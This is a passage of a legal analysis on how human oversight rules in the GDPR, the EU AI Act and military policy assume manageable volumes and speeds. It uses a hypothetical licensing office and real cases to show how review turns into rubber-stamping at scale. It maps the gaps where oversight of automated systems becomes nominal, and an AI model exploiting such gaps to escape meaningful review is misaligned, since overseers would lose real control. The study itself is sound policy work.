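# Hidden assumptions about speed and scale in AI oversight law

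## Human oversight rules and the facts they take for granted

Human oversight, in law, is the role a rule requires a person to play in reviewing, supervising, correcting or stopping an automated system. Data protection law, artificial intelligence law and military policy all include such requirements. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argued in *Humans in the Loop* that law already regularly affects whether people stay in automated decision processes or drop out of them, often with poor results. Few of the rules state how many decisions the overseer may face, how fast they may arrive, or how far the system's ability may exceed the overseer's.

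The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who develop AI systems (providers) and those who use them (deployers). Its Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit or border control. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the high-risk rules for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the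 use of force", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army site. The directive dates from 2012 and the department revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### One office, at 40 applications a day and at 40,000

Suppose an office decides applications for trading licences. It has four officers, each with seven hours a day for casework. Software reads every application and recommends a grant or a refusal. Under the office's rules, no decision takes effect until an officer has opened the recommendation and approved or rejected it.

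At 40 applications a day, the rule works. The officers have 28 hours between them, or 42 minutes per application. In that time an officer can read the file, ring the applicant about a missing certificate and decide that the software is wrong.

Then the office takes over licensing for the whole country and receives 40,000 applications a day, with the same staff, software and rule. The same 1,680 minutes now allow about two and a half seconds per application. The officers can still comply by opening each recommendation, pressing "approve" and moving to the next. An inspector who compares the log with the rule will find 40,000 human approvals, each recorded before the decision took effect, and no breach, even though nobody has examined the applications. The office would need 4,000 officers to restore the 42 minutes per application. The rule does not require it to hire them, and hiring them would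 cancel most of the saving that made the software worth buying. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also makes the point that overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out a task through many actions of their own, can cost enough to undermine the reason for using them.

The figures are invented, but similar things have happened in real offices. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override it, but heavy workloads, limited training and local managers who discouraged overrides kept them from doing so effectively. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many passed the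 notices on without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number issued. Management pressure contributed to the failures in both cases, so neither shows the effect of volume alone, but both show that a formal power to reject automated decisions can go unused for years.

EU guidelines from 2018, which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, already warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. That rule would cover an office whose officers never reject anything. It is much less clear whether it covers officers who reject 20 applications a day, and so plainly influence some results, but spend only a couple of seconds on each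 of the other 39,980. An article in JOLT Digest, published by Harvard's journal of law and technology, makes the general criticism that laws such as the AI Act require oversight without ensuring the capacity for it.

### What makes an assumption hidden

A hidden assumption is a fact that a rule does not state but that must be true for obeying the rule to achieve its purpose. The licensing rule depends on the hidden assumption that applications stay within the officers' review capacity, which is the number of cases a given staff can examine properly in a given time.

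There was once no need to write that down, because when officers made every decision themselves, the office could not issue more decisions than they had time to make. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) calls practical limits of this sort "latent structural constraints". They are by-products of the current state of technology, and they hold back unwanted conduct about as reliably as a law would. Surden applied the idea to privacy, where the labour of collecting and searching scattered records long protected people's anonymity without any statute. Because nobody enacted such a constraint, policymakers tend to overlook it, and a new technology can remove it suddenly. Decision software removed the one on the licensing office, because the number of decisions no longer depended on the hours of the people answerable for them.

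*Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski, 2021) described a closely related problem from the lawmaker's side. Kaminski borrowed the idea of an "imagined regulatory scene" from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. It means the typical situation people have in mind when they frame a legal principle. Balkin and Siegel focused mostly on what happens when someone applies an old principle in an entirely new setting. Kaminski looked at cases where the setting stays recognisable but the balance of forces inside it shifts, so that the law loses its effect while its text stays the same. The licensing office fits Kaminski's version because it still has officers, files and a rule about approval.

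One way to test a rule is therefore to imagine that the volume of decisions, their pace or the system's ability is many times greater, while everyone still does exactly what the text requires. If the rule would no longer achieve its purpose, it was relying on the old quantity.

Some rules still work when the number of decisions rises. A duty to record each decision works about as well at 40,000 decisions a day as at 40, because software can write the records. A rule can also explicitly limit workload. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload quota for each operator's shift. If the licensing rule contained a properly set quota, a thousandfold rise in applications would force the office to hire, slow down or openly break the rule. The checklist is a self-assessment aid for EU institutions and does not impose a binding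 quota.

Even if every rule fails when the number of cases grows enough, some failures are easier to notice than others. A court that must hear both sides could not do so with a thousand times the cases, but it also could not issue a thousand times the judgments. Its backlog would grow, people would complain, and somebody would have to find more judges or change the procedure. The licensing office can issue a thousand times the decisions on the day the applications arrive, without a backlog to show that review has not kept up. This problem can arise wherever an organisation can increase its output without increasing its review, so the argument does not depend on forecasting a thousandfold increase.

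The 2025 EDPS paper lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including that operators know what to do and that they have real authority to decide. Many of these could fail even at 40 applications a day. The multiplication test identifies only those assumptions that may have been true when someone wrote the rule but stop being true as the system grows.

### In the loop, on the loop, and on request

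Oversight rules put the person in different positions. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person acts on it, as in the licensing office. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. They place the break between the two at levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation, where it looks like one more small step. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto.

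Moving a human from in the loop to on the loop means that a failure to respond lets a decision through instead of blocking it. If an officer who must approve each licence falls behind, the licences are delayed, but if the officer can only veto them, they all go through. Overload in the loop therefore produces either a queue, which managers notice, or hurried approvals, which they may miss. Overload on the loop may produce no visible sign.

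Under a third arrangement, review on request, a person looks at a case only if someone affected asks. UK data protection law provides for this. *Humans in the lead* (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026) explains that people subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects have rights to obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the outcome. The workload then depends on the number of requests. If the licensing software refuses one application in ten, and one refused applicant in twenty asks for a review, the office gets one request a week at the old volume and 200 a day at the new one. At 42 minutes each, those 200 reviews need 20 officers, which is five times the present staff but far fewer than the 4,000 needed to review every application. However, review on request finds only the errors that someone has a reason to report, and applicants who wrongly received a licence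 will not ask for a review.

These labels are used in different ways and can mislead. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, the EU's ethics guidelines add a "human in command", who supervises at a high level and decides when to use the system at all. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds that "human in the loop" in weapons debates generally conveys only "a degree of direct human involvement". *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, warns that everything depends on how broadly one draws the loop. A manager who signs off the licensing software's settings once a month is in the loop for the settings, but not for any of the million or so applications that follow.

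### What the oversight is for

Growth in scale strains the purposes of human oversight in different ways. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, reviewed the literature on oversight and fairness and identified three purposes: a person can catch the system's errors and biases, answer for its decisions, and bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims.

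If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the office produces about four wrong recommendations a week at the old volume and 800 a day at the new one, while the time to find them shrinks to seconds. Reducing errors is the one purpose of oversight that a better system can largely serve by itself. Software ten times as accurate would make 80 errors a day, and the public would be better off even if the officers caught none of them. The officers' task would get harder, though, since each would be looking for some 20 errors among 10,000 recommendations.

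Accountability loses part of its value as the volume of decisions grows, even though an office can print an officer's name under any number of them. Corrêa and colleagues trace the value of liability to reparation for the victim and deterrence of careless conduct. The office can still compensate an applicant it has wronged, but the threat of blame cannot make an officer more careful when two and a half seconds leave no time for care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a useful criterion: responsibility must trace back to someone who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it, not to a manager in title only. The speed of AI agents makes this worse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that agents already outrun the legally responsible person's span of control where one human oversees a single agent, and that the mismatch becomes acute where a few people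 answer for many agents.

Individual consideration takes time for each person, even when the system is accurate. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns of a learning disability or of siblings who need care at home. A similar case in licensing is an applicant whose papers are late because of a death in the family. One could reply that a capable system might ask about such things too, and that a hearing matters only because it leads to better decisions. On that view, individual consideration is just a way of catching errors. Corrêa and colleagues treat empathy as distinctly human, and for anyone who agrees, even flawless software would not remove the need for a person. Review on request suits individual consideration fairly well, since those who most want a hearing can ask for one, provided they know that they can.

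### Four assumptions

The multiplication test turns up four assumptions again and again in oversight rules.

1. People can count decisions one by one. Each licence application ends in one decision, so "approve each decision" has a clear meaning. It has much less when software first ranks the applicants and an officer sees only the top of the list, or when an AI agent takes hundreds of small steps towards a result. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that the drafters of existing laws did not generally have in view the "micro-decisions and actions of billions of AI agents".

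2. There is time to review them. How much time depends on the question as well as the number of cases. The EDPS paper contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a glance, with judging whether the photograph shows an offence.

3. There is time to act before harm. The relevant span is the intervention window, the time between the first visible sign of a fault and the moment its harm can no longer be undone. An officer can often revoke a mistaken licence the next morning. Baum and Laux give the opposite case, a car's automatic emergency braking, which is over before anyone could correct it.

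4. The reviewer can tell a good output from a bad one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge saw the difficulty in 1983, in a passage that the EDPS paper quotes: an organisation installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working.

These assumptions can fail separately, and the remedies differ. Hiring 4,000 officers would restore the time for review but would not help an officer who cannot see what is wrong with a recommendation. Slowing the system down would allow more time to intervene, but it would not settle what counts as one decision.

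## What counts as one decision: Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 regulates decisions one at a time. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The second paragraph exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on contract or consent, the third paragraph requires the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) to provide at least human intervention, a chance for people to give their point of view and a way to contest the decision.

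In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) find that Article 22 requires a human in the loop by default, but only a human available on request once an exception applies. These arrangements assume that a person has time for every case under the default, and that most people will not ask for a human under the exceptions.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

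Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22(1) is a ban or a right that someone must invoke. EU regulators treated it as a ban in their 2018 guidelines. Most scholars and two Dutch district courts agreed, according to Lazcoz and de Hert, though Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that it is a right. A ban creates much more work for the controller, which must put a person into every covered decision from the start unless an exception applies. Under a right to object, the controller could automate everything and wait for objections.

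*Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary that draws mainly on German law, defines a "decision" as a choice between at least two options that is made in an individual case and has an effect in the outside world. Even simple if-then logic can produce one, but the decision must evaluate something about the person, so a door lock that only matches a fingerprint does not count. General rules and mere recommendations do not count either.

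That definition covers a refused licence but not the settings behind the refusal. Suppose a manager raises the software's pass mark from 60 to 65, and 3,000 applicants who would have received a licence are now refused. Each refusal is a "decision", even though nobody made it individually, but the manager's deliberate choice is not, because it set a general rule.

As examples of "legal or similarly significant effects", the commentary gives the termination of a contract, which is clearly a legal effect, and the automatic rejection of an online credit application, which is a significant one. Personalised advertising and small price differences usually fall below the threshold. According to the commentary, Article 22 covers only adverse decisions, which would exclude every wrongly granted licence. That reading is open to some doubt because the equivalent rule in the EU's 2016 directive on police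 data refers to an "adverse" legal effect, and Article 22 does not.

According to the commentary, "human intervention" in the third paragraph requires the reviewer to examine the merits and actually consider what the person has submitted, even if the reviewer then confirms the original result. Letting people choose from a menu of prepared statements is not enough. The paragraph does not specify how long a review should take or how many reviews one employee may handle.

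### What the drafters had in view

The idea comes from France's data protection law of January 1978, which followed a public outcry over a government plan to link administrative files through a single identification number. Under Article 2 of that law, no court decision that assessed human behaviour could rest on automated processing that produced a profile of the person, while administrative and private decisions of that kind could not have such processing as their *sole* basis. The French legislature therefore knew how to write the rule without "solely", but the EU adopted the second, weaker version.

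Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate someone's work performance, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Lazcoz and de Hert describe Article 15 as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented. Article 22 of the GDPR replaced it in 2018 and dropped the requirement that the processing be meant to evaluate the person.

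None of these texts gives a number of decisions, so readers have to infer from the examples how many the drafters expected. In a 1992 memorandum on the draft directive, the European Commission worried that a human decision-maker might attach too much weight to the output of "expert systems" and so abdicate responsibility. This suggests an official considering one case at a time with a computer's output to hand. The GDPR's own examples, in recital 71, are the refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention, which also happen to one applicant at a time.

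The drafters knew something of mass processing, since computers were already issuing bills and scoring borrowers in large numbers. But they could more easily take for granted that human involvement was expensive. An organisation that paid an employee to handle a file usually got some handling in return, because somebody had to read the file before anything could happen. "Not solely automated" was then a fair stand-in for "a person considered it". Once software does the reading, an employer can pay for a few seconds of a person's presence without that person considering the file at all. The Commission's memorandum shows that it foresaw deference to machines, but the word "solely" does not address deference by a person who is formally in charge.

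### A score, a dismissal and a ranking

The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates credit scores and sends them to lenders. When a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the calculation. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared a figure and that the lender had made the decision. In case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that the applicant would otherwise be unable to get the information from either company, because SCHUFA would not have to provide it and the lender would not have it.

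The ruling closed that gap, but it made decisions harder to count. Whether a score counts as a decision now depends on whether the bank follows it or reads the whole file, so SCHUFA cannot tell from its own records how many decisions it has made. The *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* commentary notes that the Court also left open how strong the reliance must be. It adds that credit agencies protect themselves with contracts that forbid customers to rely on the score to a determining degree. These contracts formally put a human into the process, but the bank's staff may have no more time than before to review each file.

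In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the dismissal of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees on its risk team had reviewed the signals, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the human part was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first. The judges could reach that conclusion because each dismissal was a distinct event, with a date and a driver prepared to sue over it.

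In rulings given the same day, the court also applied Article 22 to Uber's automated allocation of rides and to fraud scores used by Ola, another ride-hailing company. The article is much harder to apply to ride allocation. A driver who receives 30 offers a day for 250 days gets 7,500 in a year. Hardly any single offer matters, but together they provide the driver's income. If each allocation is a separate decision, none passes the significance test. The allocation system as a whole would pass if it counted as the decision, but it is unclear what a human who intervenes would review. The court looked at the effect on drivers' work and income, which seems the more sensible approach but leaves that question open. Chains of actions by AI agents raise the same difficulty.

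Rankings have a similar problem. Suppose software ranks job applicants by promise, and a recruiter has time to read only the top 50 applications. Ten go unread if 60 people apply, and 4,950 if 5,000 do. The recruiter works just as carefully in both cases and makes a real choice among the 50, so the hiring process has a human in it. But in the larger pool, the software's ranking alone decides the outcome for 99 per cent of applicants.

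Legal opinion differs on whether those applicants were subject to a decision. According to the commentary, automated pre-selection usually doesn't affect applicants seriously enough to count, because it is just a step towards a choice that a human makes later. The commentary makes an exception where the selection itself is the final decision. That seems to cover an applicant ranked 3,000th, since nothing else appears to have decided the outcome. The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines discuss a nearly identical example, in which a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications. They suggest that fully automated sifting might be *necessary* for entering into a contract, since nobody could practically read them all. The guidelines treat the sifting as covered by Article 22, but allow it under the contract exception because of the volume. The volume that makes human review impossible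 thus becomes a legal reason for not requiring it in advance. Rejected applicants could still ask for a human to look again, but if even a tenth of them did, the employer would have thousands of applications to read.

### The edge at "solely"

A solely automated decision must fall under one of the three exceptions, and the controller must tell people about it and explain the logic involved. In contract and consent cases, the controller must also provide human intervention on request. If a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, none of these duties under Article 22 and the linked information rules apply, though ordinary data protection rights, such as access to one's own data, remain. There is no intermediate category that gives reduced protection when human involvement is limited.

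This makes a small amount of human involvement valuable to the controller. In the licensing office, approving in two and a half seconds instead of 42 minutes saves nearly 42 minutes of wages on every application. More decisions also mean more people who might sue, but each would have to prove what happened in a few seconds of one officer's day. The maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of the organisation's turnover, regardless of how many decisions it took.

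On paper, the law deals with this well. According to the commentary, a decision escapes being solely automated only if the case handler has real discretion and uses it. Random spot checks do not count, and neither does weeding out obviously implausible results. If officers reject 20 applications a day and wave through the other 39,980, their involvement in the 20 does not carry over to the rest, so the office has taken 39,980 solely automated decisions. Under the same commentary, a decision-support system (software that recommends an action which a person formally decides on) can become an automated decision-maker when staff lack the time or expertise to check it.

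According to the commentary, a high rate of agreement with the software is evidence of rubber-stamping, but not conclusive proof. A careful officer checking good software will also agree with it nearly all the time. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a perfect reviewer rejects 800 of the 40,000 recommendations, and an officer who rejects 20 looks careless. If it is wrong in one case in 2,000, the perfect reviewer also rejects 20. The agreement rate therefore becomes less useful for distinguishing real review from token review as the software improves. The commentary suggests requiring case handlers to give reasons when they *follow* the software. Those reasons would provide some evidence of real review, though software can write them too.

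The affected person will also find it hard to find out. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that nobody has a right to know about the human whose involvement took the decision outside Article 22. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", expect that the vast majority of AI deployments will involve a human somewhere and so lack the protection for solely automated decisions. They say that what people know about those systems could easily be "not much". Article 86 of the AI Act narrows this gap for high-risk systems by giving a right to an explanation even when the decision is not solely automated.

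The GDPR already requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance and to assess risky processing in advance through a data protection impact assessment. Lazcoz and de Hert propose using these assessments to gather continuing evidence that the human involvement is meaningful, which would shift the burden away from the individual. This is a better way to catch the problem at the licensing office than a lawsuit by one applicant, because the pattern is visible only across thousands of cases. The approach depends on an authority reading the assessments and having a standard to judge them by.

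### When many people ask for a review

When decisions are reviewed on request, the reviewers' workload depends on how many people contest them, which depends partly on how hard it is to contest. Someone who wants a review has to know that the decision was automated, understand it well enough to object, and find the time to write a request.

Some of these obstacles are shrinking. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that controllers must explain which of a person's data they used and how, in a form the person can understand. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. A better explanation makes it easier to spot a mistake, and software can now draft an objection in a minute. If half of refused applicants asked the licensing office for a review, instead of one in twenty, the office would need 200 review officers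 instead of 20.

So the safeguard is workable partly because people seldom use it. The low rate of requests may mean that accurate software with clear explanations gives people little to complain about, but it may also mean that applicants never learned of their rights. The failure is at least easier to notice here than in the licensing office. Article 12 of the GDPR gives controllers one month to respond to a request, with up to two more months depending on "the complexity and number of the requests". An overloaded controller will miss these deadlines unless it reviews each case in seconds. The problem with "solely" would then recur at the review stage.

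Regulators sometimes enforce the safeguards. Lazcoz and de Hert report that in 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million, partly for failing to provide the safeguards for its riders.

### How regulators and legislators define involvement

Meaningful human involvement, as opposed to a formal sign-off, requires someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Official definitions generally cover authority and information, but they cover time much less often.

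The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Considering all the data must take some time, so a court could infer a minimum review time from this requirement. The regulators did not state one, and in their recruitment example they treat the volume of applications only as a reason to automate.

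The Spanish authority, the AEPD, goes further and includes among its criteria the time a person needs for *each* decision within their remit. It gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which comes to 21 pages a minute, and concludes that this would generally not be feasible. It adds that other duties can make supervision impossible in practice. The procedure must also let the person step in before the decision takes effect, which may not be possible when someone is about to board a flight. These criteria are recommendations for assessing a system and set no binding limit.

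The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful, so they could add a workload limit later without a new Act. The Act also narrowed the general restriction to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may fully automate other significant decisions if they inform people and offer review on request. Many decisions that the old Article 22 restricted by default therefore now require review only on request, and this system depends on few people asking.

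California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision. The agency dropped that wording, which left the rules with much the same limit as Article 22, which applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

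| Text | What the person must have or do | Time to review | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines, 2018 | Authority and competence to change the decision; considers all relevant data | Not mentioned | Only as a reason to automate |
| AEPD criteria | Authority, training, independence, information and resources | Yes, for each decision | Yes, with a worked example |
| UK Act, 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
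| California rules, 2025 | Can interpret the output; analyses it with other information; can change the decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

California's three conditions are the most concrete of the binding ones, and an officer who presses "approve" without looking would fail them. An officer who looks at everything for a few seconds would fail them less clearly, because the rules do not define how much analysis is enough.

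### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. This bill is separate from the one that amended the AI Act. It would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when they are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on such decisions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) made a similar objection.

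The proposal would keep the three exceptions, so its change in structure may matter less than its change to one of them. It would let a controller rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have taken the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, and a human decision is arguably such a method. The proposal would rule out that argument, which is already disputed. According to the *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* commentary, the decision must be necessary for the contract, but its automation need not be.

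EU governments in the Council backed away from the new structure but kept the easier contract test. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the structural change from an early compromise. In April the Council presidency confirmed in an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that its text kept a prohibition with limited exemptions. Under Recital 38 of the May compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a controller may fully automate a decision even though a human could take it. If several *automated* solutions are equally effective, the controller should choose the least intrusive, but the comparison no longer includes human review. Lenders and employers could use this reading to automate more decisions and provide human review only on request. The recital does not mention how many reviews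 their staff could handle.

The package also affects the rights people use to find out what happened to them. In the May text, a controller may refuse a request as excessive if it can demonstrate an abusive intention, although repeated requests are not automatically abusive. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights at work. Without the information from such requests, a worker has little basis for asking for a review.

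As of December 2026, none of this is law. Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October, two weeks after a first attempt failed, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The European Parliament had more than 1,000 amendments to consider and had not yet adopted its own position, which it must do before negotiations with the Council can start. On 7 December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks inside the Parliament had paused after a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The 2016 wording of Article 22 continues to apply until Parliament and Council agree on a text.

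## Effective oversight: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The test in Article 14 of the AI Act is whether people can oversee a system effectively, whereas the test in Article 22 of the GDPR is whether a person took part in a decision. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and the provider must meet it before putting the system on the market. The deployer, whose staff will oversee the system, has separate duties under Article 26. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many outputs one person may oversee or sets a minimum time for reviewing them.

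Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, gives tools for assessing permit and licence applications as an example of systems outside the high-risk group. The licensing office example therefore needs a small change here. Tools that decide who gets essential public benefits are on the high-risk list, so suppose that the same four officers now decide benefit claims, with the same software and the same rise from 40 cases a day to 40,000.

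### What the provider must build

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text, July 2026) requires providers to design systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". If somebody has to watch a system that runs day and night, 168 hours a week, keeping one person on duty takes about five employees working 35 hours each. The word "can" also allows a lighter arrangement, in which somebody only has to be able to look in, and this takes far fewer people. Either way, the paragraph assumes that the system works at a pace a person can follow. It sets no limit on how much one person on duty may cover.

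Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy. The overseer is therefore supposed to catch faults that the engineers did not fix. In a crude system, these might include refusing a claim because of a misread date, which any officer can spot. Engineers will already have fixed such faults in a much better system, so the remaining ones are those that specialists missed, and the paragraph assumes that an overseer can still recognise them.

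Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Before the system goes on the market, the provider must build these measures into it, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. This assumes that the provider can foresee how heavily customers will use the system. Two benefits offices could buy the same software with the same manual, one to process 40 claims a day and the other to process 40,000.

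A provider could deal with this by putting a limit in the instructions. The Act's definition of "intended purpose" includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies there (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page). If the instructions limited each officer to ten claims a day, a deployer that exceeded the limit would be breaking them. But Article 14 does not expressly require such a limit, and a provider that set one would make its product more expensive to run than a rival's.

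Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | What it assumes | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | A person can tell abnormal behaviour from normal | How many outputs or systems one person monitors |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | People who know about the bias resist it better | Whether anyone must measure the effect |
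| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A person can understand the output in the time available | How much time that is |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation" | The person notices the situation while the result is still reversible | Who picks out the cases that need attention |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The person is faster than the harm, and the organisation can manage without the system | How quickly the stop must work, and who does the work meanwhile |

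Point (c) may conflict with the independence an overseer needs. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive-care clinician who supervises an early-warning system. After long use, the clinician has learned to identify dangerous cases the way the system does, and relies on this even when overriding the system. Such a person may interpret the output very well and still share the system's blind spots.

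Point (e) rests on an easily overlooked assumption that the organisation can manage without the system. In an office that receives 40 claims a day, officers can stop the software and decide every claim by hand. If an office that receives 40,000 can also decide only 40 by hand, stopping the software leaves 39,960 people a day without a decision. The stop button works equally well there, but the manager has a strong reason not to let anyone press it. A "safe state" is also harder to define for a system that pays benefits than for a machine tool, because people may go without money while the system is stopped.

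### Two people for each biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to *In Principle*, this is the only case in which the Act expressly requires a human in the loop.

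The rule assumes that matches are fairly rare. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces a day and one in a thousand produces a false match. If each of the two reviewers needs five minutes per match, checking the 100 false matches takes 1,000 minutes, or a day's work for two or three people. At ten million faces a day, it takes about 240 people. An authority with too few reviewers would build up a visible backlog of unconfirmed matches, unless the reviewers started confirming matches at a glance. A second reviewer also adds less protection if both look at the same pair of photographs with the same score beside them. The paragraph requires them to verify separately, but it does not specify what each may see.

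The requirement for two people does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A busy border crossing would probably produce many matches, so the exception could remove the requirement where it would otherwise force an authority to hire more staff or scan fewer people. The paragraph does not specify whether a high number of matches justifies calling the requirement disproportionate.

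### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention time. A regulator could reasonably read "support" to include enough colleagues to share the work. The EDPS paper on human oversight, part of its TechDispatch (2025) series, lists "appropriate and sufficient time for review" as a separate thing organisations should provide.

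Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures. An office that assigns four officers to 40,000 claims a day can cite this paragraph in its defence. The defence is incomplete, because the freedom covers how the office implements the measures and does not allow it to skip them. But if the provider's instructions say only that "a trained officer should review the recommendations", it is hard to show that four officers are too few.

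*In Principle* points out a more basic gap, which is that no provision expressly requires deployers to use a high-risk system under human oversight. They must follow the provider's instructions and choose suitable people for whatever oversight takes place. *In Principle* nevertheless concludes that the duty exists, because the instructions have to describe the oversight measures and the recitals treat oversight as necessary for safety. That seems right, but it means that the strictness of the duty depends largely on what the provider's instructions require.

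Other duties in Article 26 scale better. Deployers must monitor how the system operates, and must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. High volume can help with monitoring. A fault that affects one claim in a thousand occurs about once in 25 working days at the small office and 40 times a day at the large one, where a statistician would have a much better chance of noticing it. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. For the large office, those logs cover some five million decisions, but software writes them and nobody has to read them all.

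Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded footage for a suspect or convicted person. The deployer must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, except when investigators are first identifying a suspect from objective facts. The request goes to a judicial authority, or to an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. This requirement assumes that there are few enough searches for someone to consider each request. The paragraph also bars the police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of such a system, which raises the same problem of token reviewers as Article 22 of the GDPR.

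### Judging every output, or supervising the system

Article 14 supports two readings of the overseer's job, and they have very different consequences for an office that grows.

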